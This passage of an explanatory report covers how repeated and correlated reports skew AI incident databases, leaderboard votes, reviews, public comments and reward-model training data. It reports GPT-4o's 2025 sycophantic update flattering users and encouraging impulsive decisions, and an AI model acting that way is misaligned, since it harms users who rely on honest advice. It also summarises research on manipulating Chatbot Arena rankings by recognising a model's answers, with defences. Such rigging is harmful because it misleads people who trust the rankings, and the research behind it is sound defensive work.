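*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk McGregor (2026) gave on 14 May, put the AI Incident Database at 6,173 reports. Two weeks earlier, incident numbers had reached 1,470, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). That is about 4.2 reports per incident. By September, the database's page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed incident 1697 and report 7977. These are identification numbers, not totals, and editors retire an incident number when they merge two records of one event.

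The ratio has stayed close to four for years, but it differs a great deal between types of harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give figures for two of them:

| | Incidents | Reports | Reports per incident | Share of all incidents | Share of all reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-driving vehicles (to February 2025) | 75 | 565 | 7.5 | 6% | 11% |
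| Deepfakes (to September 2025) | 296 | 1,114 | 3.8 | 25% | 21% |
| Whole database (October 2025) | 1,200 | 5,300 | 4.4 | | |

Deepfake incidents outnumber self-driving incidents by almost four to one, but deepfake reports outnumber self-driving reports by only two to one. If the gap in incidents were small enough, self-driving vehicles would have more reports despite having fewer incidents. For example, at the same number of reports per incident, 100 deepfake incidents would produce about 380 reports and 60 self-driving incidents about 450, so self-driving vehicles would look like the bigger problem to anyone counting articles.

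Neither column measures press coverage very well. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to add reports that contribute new facts or primary documents and discourage reprints of the same story, so the ratio of about four already reflects that selection.

Trends also depend on the unit. Editors added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, a rise of 36%. But many of the events had happened months or years earlier, so sorting them by event date would give a different curve. The numbers for earlier years are also still being updated, according to a warning on Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart of AIID's yearly totals.

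Incidents per mile driven is a third possible unit for self-driving cars, because California publishes their mileage. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27), but a flat count during a large expansion is at least not a sign that driving became more dangerous per mile.

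### The hard cases

One faulty system can harm thousands of people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. The database treats the scandal as one incident, though each family's case could reasonably count as a separate one. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended.

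Events counted as one incident can differ greatly in scale. In the next *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists an automated moderation system's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 Discord users as one incident. Two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and these crashes are listed as two incidents. Both decisions follow the rules, but a count of incidents gives the two crashes together twice the weight of the bans.

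Deepfake campaigns raise the same problem, with the complication that each target may have its own news story. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to be one incident if the same people used the same tools for the same purpose, but they prefer separate incidents when sources document distinct victims, dates or countries. The August roundup lists an investment scam that ran across 15,500 web domains as one incident. It has separate incidents for two Florida households whose missing dogs appeared in fake vet-bill appeals.

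Editors may also record both the whole campaign and one episode within it, link the two records, and attach the same article to both. This helps readers find the episode, but an analyst who counts incidents without checking the links will count the episode twice.

Human editors can group reports more easily when they follow a single developing story. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation. They explain that the regulator's notice belongs with the original incident. Lawsuits, recalls, apologies and revised casualty figures usually do too. These follow-ups add reports, but the database still counts one incident. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may remove the incident.

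### How the OECD's monitor groups articles

The OECD's monitor groups news stories by event every day without an editor, using the steps described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into *incidents*, where AI led to harm, *hazards*, where it plausibly could, and unrelated news. For each incident or hazard group, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another language model checks whether any of them belongs with the new group. If none does, the software creates a new entry.

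The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so the regulator's notice about the robotaxi could become a second entry. Events that keep producing news, such as a death followed by a lawsuit, a trial and a verdict, are often serious and are the most likely to be counted more than once.

Duplicates also get through within the four days. In early October 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,100 entries. One, dated 3 October, concerned a deepfake video of the actress Janhvi Kapoor based on the song "Chuttamalle", and another, dated 4 October, concerned an AI-altered video of her based on the same song. The monitor appears to have failed to match these two. Three more entries dated 3 October covered overlapping hacks of South Korean financial firms, and two of them included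 the same leak of 146 loan agents' details, though the hacks may justify more than one entry. These few recent entries can't establish a duplication rate.

The monitor's total is also large because its definition is broader. For example, its recent hazards include a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned about superintelligence. Comparing its 18,100 entries with AIID's roughly 1,700 incidents therefore reveals little about which database misses more harm.

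The last major change in the documented method came in November 2024, when language models replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD has been relabelling earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, any trend that spans November 2024 may partly reflect the change in method.

### How much repetition a news archive contains

The numbers are firmer for *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a research dataset built in a similar way. Its creators extracted 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents from English and Chinese news archives, AIID and another incident collection. Their software grouped these reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident had 4.9 reports and the largest had 151, while 30% had only one.

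The average understates the loss of information because the groups are so unequal. Suppose all reports of an incident repeat the same facts, and an analyst wants to know what share of incidents involve fraud. An estimate from all 264,776 reports would be about as precise as one from 12,300 independent reports, because the famous incidents dominate. Counting each incident once would make the estimate as precise as one from up to 54,386 independent reports, more than four times as many, with no new data.

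An automatic count of AI incidents can be much too high or far too low, depending on the rule for grouping reports. Zhang and colleagues tested their software on reports that human editors had already sorted into 351 incidents, and it produced 476 groups, or 36% too many. It produced the extra groups because they had deliberately chosen a cautious rule, under which a report joins a group only if it matches every report already there. When they let reports join through a chain of matches, with A matching B and B matching C, more than 260,000 reports ended up in one group.

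### Attention links events that have nothing else in common

Even if every news story were grouped with the right event, incident counts would still have another source of error. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents in AIID's records rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) distinguishes three possible causes of such a rise: more harm per use of AI, more use of AI, and a greater chance that somebody notices and reports the harm. The third makes reports of unrelated events correlate, as publicity did with reports of autism after vaccination. When a topic is in the news, journalists look for more examples, so a jump in recorded incidents partly reflects their interest.

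Editors can have the same effect. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. At least 13 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, about 9%, name Kosovo in their titles, though the country has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search filled a gap in the record, but it also made Kosovo look unusually troubled compared with countries that nobody had searched as closely.

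Abraham and colleagues compared AIID's news-based counts with an official record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, whether or not it makes the news. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly number of these collisions had a correlation of only 0.12 with AIID's monthly number of self-driving incidents. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

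The two series cover slightly different events, since AIID includes other states and harms other than collisions, while the official record includes minor bumps. Even so, the correlation is so low that the news-based count was nearly useless for telling bad months from good ones. Duplicate stories cannot explain the low correlation, because Abraham and colleagues counted incidents rather than articles.

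The direction of the error is hard to predict. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID in an index for insurers, notes that public interest in AI can raise the number of reported incidents just as usage grows, creating a false link between incidents and usage. But journalists may also stop covering ordinary failures as AI becomes routine, and the paper suggests that this underreporting is probably the larger effect. Trends in the OECD's monitor are similarly hard to interpret. Its front page states that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share could mean that AI is getting safer, or only that newspapers are running more stories about AI companies.

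News stories and databases can also draw on each other. Abraham and colleagues describe how an AIID blog post in 2026 called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story whose headline included the words "study finds". A reader or an automated monitor might mistake the two for separate sources.

### From incident databases to AI systems

AI models now read these databases and turn them into labels, scores and summaries. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, for example, a language model reads AIID's reports and labels each incident by its cause and the kind of risk involved. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model also rates each incident's severity on a five-level scale for each of 13 kinds of harm.

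The tracker counts ten articles about one crash as one incident, but its trends still depend on where editors decide one incident ends and another begins. MIT reports that video, voice and image generators now account for around half of reported incidents, and that fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share each year from 2021 to 2025. Recording a set of election videos as a dozen incidents instead of one campaign would raise the generators' share. The effect of the Kosovo search is under 1% of all incidents, but it is large enough to matter in a quarterly trend.

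Repeated coverage might also affect the severity ratings, because the model has more articles to read about a famous incident, and these may mention more kinds of harm. The checks that MIT describes would not necessarily detect this. They compare the model's labels with those of human experts, and experts who read the same articles could be swayed in the same way. MIT advises users to treat the trends as indicative and to validate them with further analysis.

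Under the documented method of the OECD's monitor, copied articles can give an event the wrong label. After labelling an event, the language models label each of its articles, and the event takes the most common label. Suppose eight newspapers print one agency story about a near miss, while two others send their own reporters and find that someone was hurt. The event is labelled a hazard, eight articles to two, although two of the three newsrooms that investigated it found harm. The OECD has published the rule but not how often copied stories decide the result. Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by giving their classifier five representative reports per incident, however many exist.

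Repetition can also affect the matching software. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of reports that AIID and the other collection had filed under the same incident. An incident with two reports supplies one pair, but an incident with 40 can supply 780. Unless the developers limit the number of pairs per incident, most of the training pairs will come from widely covered incidents. The software may then be less accurate on obscure ones, though Zhang and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the two groups.

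One input to the insurance risk index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the number of notices that platforms receive under the EU's Digital Services Act. The paper acknowledges that several users may send notices about the same incident, but uses the total anyway. It argues that the extra notices inflate the incident index, so incidents relative to usage must have fallen more steeply than measured.

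That argument works only if duplicates make up a growing share of the notices. If every incident led to three notices throughout the period, the index would be three times too high at both the start and the end, and the percentage fall would still be correct. If users became less likely to report the same thing twice, the index would fall even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

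## User votes, reviews and complaints: repeat voters and coordinated campaigns

Most public feedback takes less effort than a notice to a platform. It can be a vote for one of two answers, a thumbs-up, a star rating or a short comment. Websites add up votes to rank AI models, and developers train reward models on ratings. Shops and government agencies count reviews and comments. All of these systems record clicks and text, and one person can produce many of both.

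### How Chatbot Arena handles common prompts

The website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has published more about its repeated votes than most collectors of feedback. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two AI models whose names are hidden, and picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each AI model a single score. Visitors may vote as often as they like, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and only votes cast before the names appear affect the ranking.

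Many first-time visitors to Chatbot Arena type "hello". *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes how the site kept at most 25 occurrences of each of the most common 0.1% of prompts. There were about 1,000 of these prompts, mostly greetings, and the limit removed about 8.6% of all votes. If 1,000 prompts are 0.1% of the total, there were about a million different prompts and at least as many votes, so these common prompts must have appeared more than 100 times each on average.

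The votes on "hello" came largely from different people, so they are correlated reports rather than copies of one opinion. They share a prompt that reveals little about which model writes better code or gives better advice. Without a cap, the ranking would credit a model thousands of times for a charming greeting. But the cap also changes what the ranking measures. A ranking meant to predict the average visitor's satisfaction should count every greeting, because visitors do type them.

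In July 2025 Arena extended the cap to the most common 0.5% of prompts, and it now removes about 10% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The program compares hashes, which are short codes computed from each text. This works well for exact duplicates but misses near-duplicates such as "hello" and "hello there", which have different hashes. Since January 2026 Arena has also removed repeated votes from its rankings of image and video generators.

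### When one visitor asks the same thing again

Prompts can also be near-duplicates. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* searched 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, counting two prompts as repeats if software scored their meanings as similar enough. About 75% of each day's prompts were not repeats of any earlier day's prompts.

Some repeats had a shared cause outside the site. Visitors like to test new models with puzzles that older ones got wrong, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". In the week of 8 August, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, visitors submitted many more of these puzzles and the share of fresh prompts fell sharply. Arena may show new models more often than others, so a new model's first few thousand votes could depend heavily on a couple of puzzles.

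Many other repeats came from the same person on the same day. A visitor asks a question, votes, and asks it again to see two more models. Arena describes 65% as the share of prompts that had appeared before in one sentence, and as the share that had not in another. Only the second description fits its other figures. If 35% of prompts were repeats, and 60% of those came from a user who had already submitted the same prompt, same-user repeats made up 21% of all prompts. Removing them would raise the unique share from 65% to about 82%, close to the 80% Arena reports.

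Arena calls these repeats encouraging because the models change each time, so one person judges several pairs of models on the same prompt by a consistent standard. This is partly right, since five battles on one prompt produce ten new answers and five real judgments, and none of the votes duplicates another.

The votes do share a rater and a prompt, though. A review of the statistics, *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), warns that several comparisons by one person may well not be independent. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many votes it takes to detect a difference between two models, and describes the results as a best case because dependence between votes can only reduce the effective sample size. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the rule of thumb is:

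Votes needed ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

It takes about 730 independent votes to distinguish a model that wins 56% of the time from one that wins half the time. If each visitor casts five votes, and votes from the same visitor have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect (the factor by which clustering increases the required sample) is 1.4, and the requirement rises to about 1,020 votes.

Positively correlated errors make an average less precise, but they can make a *difference* more precise, because subtracting one from the other cancels the part they share. Arena's argument relies on this cancellation. If two errors each have variance v and their correlation is ρ, their average has variance v(1 + ρ)/2 and their difference has variance 2v(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.2, the variance of the average is 20% higher than it would be for independent errors, and the variance of the difference is 20% lower.

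Suppose a visitor who likes long answers votes for wordy model A over a terse model, then for wordy model B over another terse one. Both A and B get too much credit, but by a similar amount, so the comparison between them is barely affected. It may even be more accurate than if two visitors with different tastes had voted. But each further vote adds the same person's taste again to the measured gap between wordy and terse models. Repeat votes from one user can therefore help rank similar models while exaggerating the differences between styles. Arena adjusts its scores for style, including answer length, which should reduce this error but not errors from tastes that the adjustment leaves out.

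How much this matters depends on ρ, which Arena's analysis does not report. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which language models rated the same item ten times and the ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. Human visitors see new answers each time, so ten of their votes should be worth far more than that.

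Some evidence also favours Arena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that seeing strong models in one battle does not make a voter harsher in the next. That rules out one way a person's consecutive votes could influence each other, though the finding doesn't cover lasting tastes.

Both of Arena's caps apply to common prompts rather than to frequent voters, so a visitor who asks an unusual question 20 times can still contribute 20 votes. When Arena changed how it calculates confidence intervals in July 2025, it explained in its announcement how it reweights battles because some models appear more often than others, but it did not mention grouping votes by voter. If each visitor's votes are positively correlated, intervals calculated without this grouping will usually be too narrow for comparisons between styles.

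When Arena's video ranking ran on the chat platform Discord, several people could vote on the same pair of clips, so a single clip that happened to turn out well could win many votes for its model. Since moving to Arena's own site, the ranking has accepted votes only from the person who wrote the prompt.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Repeat voting is a serious problem only if a small group of votes can affect the result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Checking every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking in full to confirm the change.

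| Dataset | Records removed to change the leader | Share of all records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (prompts with images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, the runner-up lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these affect Bradley–Terry scores the most, both here and in reward-model training.

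These are worst cases, since removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The dataset is also historical and much smaller than the one behind today's ranking. In slides on the study, Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. Basketball rankings fail that test too, even though the game results are not in doubt. The test mostly detects a close race at the top. MT-bench's ranking is more robust, which the researchers attribute to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so the leaders may be further apart.

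Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena. They found that, without defences such as bot protection, an attacker who could recognise a model's answers could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. The attacker would have to submit many more prompts than votes, because most head-to-head comparisons would not include the target model. Arena's team said in the 2025 preprint that it knew of no attempts to do this to the real ranking.

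The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with its developers on further defences, including logins. Logins make it harder for one person to pose as many, and rate limits cap how much one account can do. The researchers also suggest rejecting or down-weighting prompts that have appeared before. This deduplication would improve security because an attacker could no longer reuse a prompt that reveals which model is answering.

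In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, with the stated aim of excluding people who vote arbitrarily. Such a filter could also exclude people whose preferences are sincere but unusual, and it may miss an attacker who votes like everyone else except when the target model appears.

Arena has also made near-ties easier to see by printing a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, which gives the best and worst positions consistent with all the models' confidence intervals. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear at all, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A swap between first and second place is much less alarming if both models already have a spread of 1 to 2, though the spread is only as reliable as the intervals used to calculate it.

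A platform can also correct for a shared cause without removing votes. In 2026 Arena started turning some ordinary one-to-one chats into battles partway through. It found that voters in these battles favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena kept the votes and added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate this advantage separately from the models' scores.

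### Thumbs-up data as a reward

Users' ratings of a chatbot's answers can affect its training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta's assistant lets users press and hold an answer to give it a "Love" reaction. The developers labelled a million answers by whether they had received this reaction, and trained a reward model to predict the label. They then used that model's score as one of three rewards in training the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

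Love reactions are rare, so the developers raised their share of the dataset to 10%. If this increases the weight of every Love reaction equally, the reward model's predicted probabilities of a Love reaction will be too high, but its ranking of answers should stay largely the same. Uneven weights are more harmful. Unless the developers limit how many reactions they count per person, someone who reacts to 40 answers counts 40 times as much as someone who reacts once.

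OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 added a similar signal, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. This explanation does not involve repeat voting, and deduplication cannot remove a preference that many different users really have.

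Ratings from different people can also share an error because of when people rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. They seldom give one to an early clarifying question, even if it made the final answer possible. A reward model trained on these ratings learned to score flattery and long answers higher. Collecting more ratings would not average out this shared error. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using the thumbs-up model as a direct training reward and kept it only as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers.

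Another shared error develops over months. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, which must have come from a change in the voters, their prompts or the site. Chen and colleagues still found the rise when they controlled for the type of prompt, when they looked between changes to the site, and when they compared votes by the same person. They identified individuals by a code derived from each voter's network address, which can count people who share a connection as one voter, or one person who uses several connections as several voters.

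Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to please as AI in general improved. Choices between the two answers barely changed, and the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. A thumbs-down resembles "both are bad" more than a choice between answers, because the user has nothing to compare the answer with, so thumbs-downs from different years may reflect different standards, however many people gave them. For Arena's votes, subtracting the monthly change seen in other unchanged models reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

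### Fake reviews: from copied text to shared reviewers

Product reviews have a longer history of abuse, and researchers have used duplicates as evidence of fraud. Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, studied 5.8 million Amazon reviews. They wanted to train a program to recognise fakes but had no reliable examples, because people cannot tell a well-written fake from an honest review by reading it. So they used near-duplicates as a stand-in, labelling reviews as spam if almost the same text appeared under different users' names or on different products. They did not use repeats by one user on one product, since the customer may just have clicked the button twice.

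When given one review labelled as spam and one without the label, the trained program rated the labelled one as more suspicious about 78% of the time. That is well above chance, but the label marked copied reviews, so the figure measures how well the program recognises copied reviews rather than fake ones. A real customer may paste the same honest opinion under two similar printers, and a spammer who writes new text each time never gets the label.

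Ott, Choi and colleagues avoided this problem in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011) by paying people to write fake hotel reviews. Their program distinguished these from presumably honest reviews with nearly 90% accuracy, while human judges did little better than guessing. But people who write fake reviews for a study may write differently from those who sell them for a living.

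He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) had better labels for *Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, because they observed which Amazon sellers were buying reviews. These sellers' products tended to share reviewers, because the sellers recruited from the same limited market. This overlap predicted which products' sellers had bought reviews, even when the texts had nothing in common. A seller can cheaply have a language model write a thousand different reviews, but finding a thousand reviewers who have never worked for another seller costs much more. It is therefore often more useful to look for groups of connected accounts than for groups of similar texts.

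### Form letters and invented senders

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received about 22 million comments. The Pew Research Center (2017) found that only 6% of them were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38%.

Repetition on that scale does not prove fraud, because campaign groups on both sides had offered supporters a letter to sign. The New York Attorney General's office investigated the comments and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal. It hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, but they largely faked the consent, using real people's names without permission. Another 9.3 million supported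 the existing rules under invented names, and one college student submitted most of these with software.

Comparing texts cannot separate these cases. Suppose 10,000 comments arrive in one of four ways:

| What happened | People who chose to comment | Count after merging identical texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 people sign the same form letter | 10,000 | 1 |
| One person sends one text under 10,000 invented names | 1 | 1 |
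| One person has software reword the text for each invented name | 1 | 10,000 |
| A firm signs one text with 10,000 real names, without consent | None of those named | 1 |

Merging identical texts gives the right number only in the second row. In the third, it misses reworded copies, so the most elaborate deception gets the most weight. Reworded copies also appeared in 2017, when the data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules that software seemed to have assembled from interchangeable phrases. The comments looked different when read individually but shared the same sentence structure.

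Like the docetaxel reports, genuine form letters can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. If 10,000 people sign a letter saying that their provider slows down video, they have expressed 10,000 opinions about the rules. But because the organiser wrote the sentence, the letters are much closer to one report about video speeds than to 10,000.

Counting people instead of texts requires an identity check, such as a confirmation email or a login, and every check discourages some genuine participants. Polis, an online tool for public consultations in which people vote on one another's statements, favours easy access. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) explains that Polis recognises participants by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser, so anyone who deletes the file can count as a new person. Across 118 consultations with 113,257 recorded participants, the median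 participant cast 28 votes in the first session. The most active tenth cast at least 136 each, while at least a tenth cast no more than one. Vote totals would therefore mostly reflect the views of the most persistent participants, but counting participants instead would count some people twice.

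## Repeated comparisons in reward-model training

Suppose three raters compare the same two answers, and two of them prefer A. The odds for A are 2 to 1, so the score gap that best fits their votes under the Bradley–Terry model is ln 2, or 0.69. Then a faulty script writes one of the votes for A into the dataset six times instead of once. Seven of the eight records now favour A, and the best-fitting gap rises to ln 7, or 1.95, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

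The next stage of training, in which the scores steer the language model, magnifies the error. The full formula for its ideal result is:

π(answer) ∝ π_base(answer) × exp(β × r(answer))

Here π_base and π are the probabilities that the language model gives an answer before and after this stage, r is the score, and β is again the strength of the push toward high scores. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × gap). If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the results are:

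| Records in the dataset | Score gap | Boost to A's odds at β = 1 | Boost at β = 2 | Chance of A over B at β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three real votes, 2 to 1 for A | 0.69 | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Five extra copies of a vote for A | 1.95 | 7 | 49 | 98% |
| Five extra copies of the vote for B | −1.10 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 10% |

Some papers use β for the inverse quantity, a penalty on moving away from the original model, so a β of 0.5 in those papers corresponds to 2 here.

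A real reward model computes scores from the text instead of storing a separate score for every answer, so fitting one record also changes the scores of other answers. If A is the longer answer, the extra copies make the model score long answers slightly higher on every prompt. Thousands of other records counteract that effect, so this pair's gap would probably not reach ln 7 in a large dataset, but some of the error spreads to answers that nobody copied.

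Many preference datasets have only one label per pair. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best, and the gap grows until training stops. Extra copies of a record therefore act as extra training steps. If each record raises the gap by the model's current probability that B wins, one record takes the gap from 0 to 0.5, which gives A a 62% chance of winning. Eight copies in a row take it to 2.0, or 89%.

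### One ranking, up to 36 comparisons

OpenAI's researchers ran into a form of this problem when they built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. To collect comparisons faster, they asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

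Pairs from the same ranking share a prompt, a rater and many of their answers. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, then A also ranks above C, so in a ranking of nine answers, the 8 comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting its training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on the same text eight times in one pass. The researchers already knew that these models tended to overfit after one pass, and they explained the result as the same effect happening sooner.

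Their solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch and average the loss over them. The model then processes each answer once and makes one update that takes all its comparisons into account. Averaging also gives each prompt equal weight, whereas in the shuffled dataset a prompt with nine answers counted six times as much as a prompt with four. Ouyang and colleagues report a large improvement in accuracy on held-out data, but they give no figures and did not test the batching and the equal weighting separately.

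Developers today often avoid repeated comparisons by keeping one pair per prompt. Lambert lists balancing several comparisons per prompt among the variants of the standard reward model. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) drew most of its roughly 80,000 pairs from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. Each Magpie prompt came with five scored answers, and only the highest- and lowest-scoring became a pair. Developers then usually train for one or two passes over shuffled pairs, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

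The 2022 result may not apply to such runs. Liu and colleagues trained for two passes, which has much the same effect as copying every pair once, and their larger model took first place on RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models. The two projects differed in their models, data and number of exposures (two rather than eight), but repeated pairs evidently don't always do the damage OpenAI saw.

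Some current datasets still have several pairs per prompt. WildGuardMix, a safety dataset that is one of the smaller sources in the Skywork data, has multiple refusals and multiple compliant answers for most prompts, and the developers built preference pairs by matching refusals with compliant answers. Shuffling these pairs recreates the 2022 problem on a small scale.

### The same prompts in several datasets

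Developers of open reward models often pool public datasets that contain data from one another. UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated, appears in many of them. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, examined five popular preference datasets and found that one, TuluDPO, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Merging the two without checking for duplicates would give every shared pair double weight.

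The overlap also affects evaluation. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) pooled UltraFeedback, a second version of the same data called UltraFeedback-Binarized, and several other collections. Of the 24,806 pairs they set aside for their main evaluation, 89% came from the two UltraFeedback versions. They then removed 2,245 pairs (9%) whose prompts also occurred elsewhere in the data. Only 121 of the removed pairs shared a prompt with the training set, and the rest overlapped with two other held-out sets.

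The 22,561 remaining pairs contained only 12,554 different prompts. Lin and colleagues therefore averaged the results within each prompt before averaging across prompts, which stops a prompt with many pairs from dominating the overall average. Their check for repeated prompts ignored capitalization and spacing, but it would count a reworded prompt as new.

Sometimes a second dataset contains the same two answers labeled by a different judge, which makes the new record a second opinion rather than a duplicate. If the judges agree, the extra weight is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. If they disagree, the two records cancel out, and the best-fitting difference between the two answers' rewards is zero.

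Such disagreements could be common. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model called FsfairX to recheck the labels in their five datasets. In four of them, FsfairX scored the answer marked as preferred higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Merging one of these four datasets with a version relabelled by FsfairX would therefore create contradictory records for 20% to 30% of the pairs.

Contradictory preferences may have effects beyond cancelling each other out. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) mention in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposing preferences tended to pick up on irrelevant features such as text formatting. They left the details out of the main paper because they had not studied the effect enough.

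For this second Skywork project, the team collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and deduplicated across all of them at once. When two pairs had matching conversations, preferred answers and rejected answers, the team discarded the duplicate. They repeated this check before every round of data selection.

This catches a pair that two datasets copied from the same place, but it would miss a copy with one changed word. It would also miss a contradictory copy, in which the preferred and rejected answers are swapped, because that is a different record. Later steps, in which reward models and language models rechecked the labels, should have caught many of the contradictions. The description of the deduplication doesn't include the number of duplicates found or a comparison with a model trained without deduplication.

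Other results from the project show that a larger pool of comparisons does not always produce a better reward model. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data produced a model no better than the one the team started with. Scores kept rising as the team added checked pairs, and about 290,000 of these were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Redundancy may explain part of the difference, but wrong labels clearly contributed too, because reversing the labels on many of the discarded pairs improved the scores further.

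Djuhera and colleagues combined the best parts of their five datasets into a mixture of 190,000 pairs, 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Language models trained on the mixture did better than those trained on TuluDPO. For one Llama model, the average across 14 tests rose from 54.0 to 56.0. But they had removed duplicates, poor prompts and doubtful labels together, so here too the gain can't be credited to deduplication.

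### When training prompts also appear in the test

A training record can also duplicate a test question. Researchers call this contamination, and the usual concern is that a model can score well by remembering the test.

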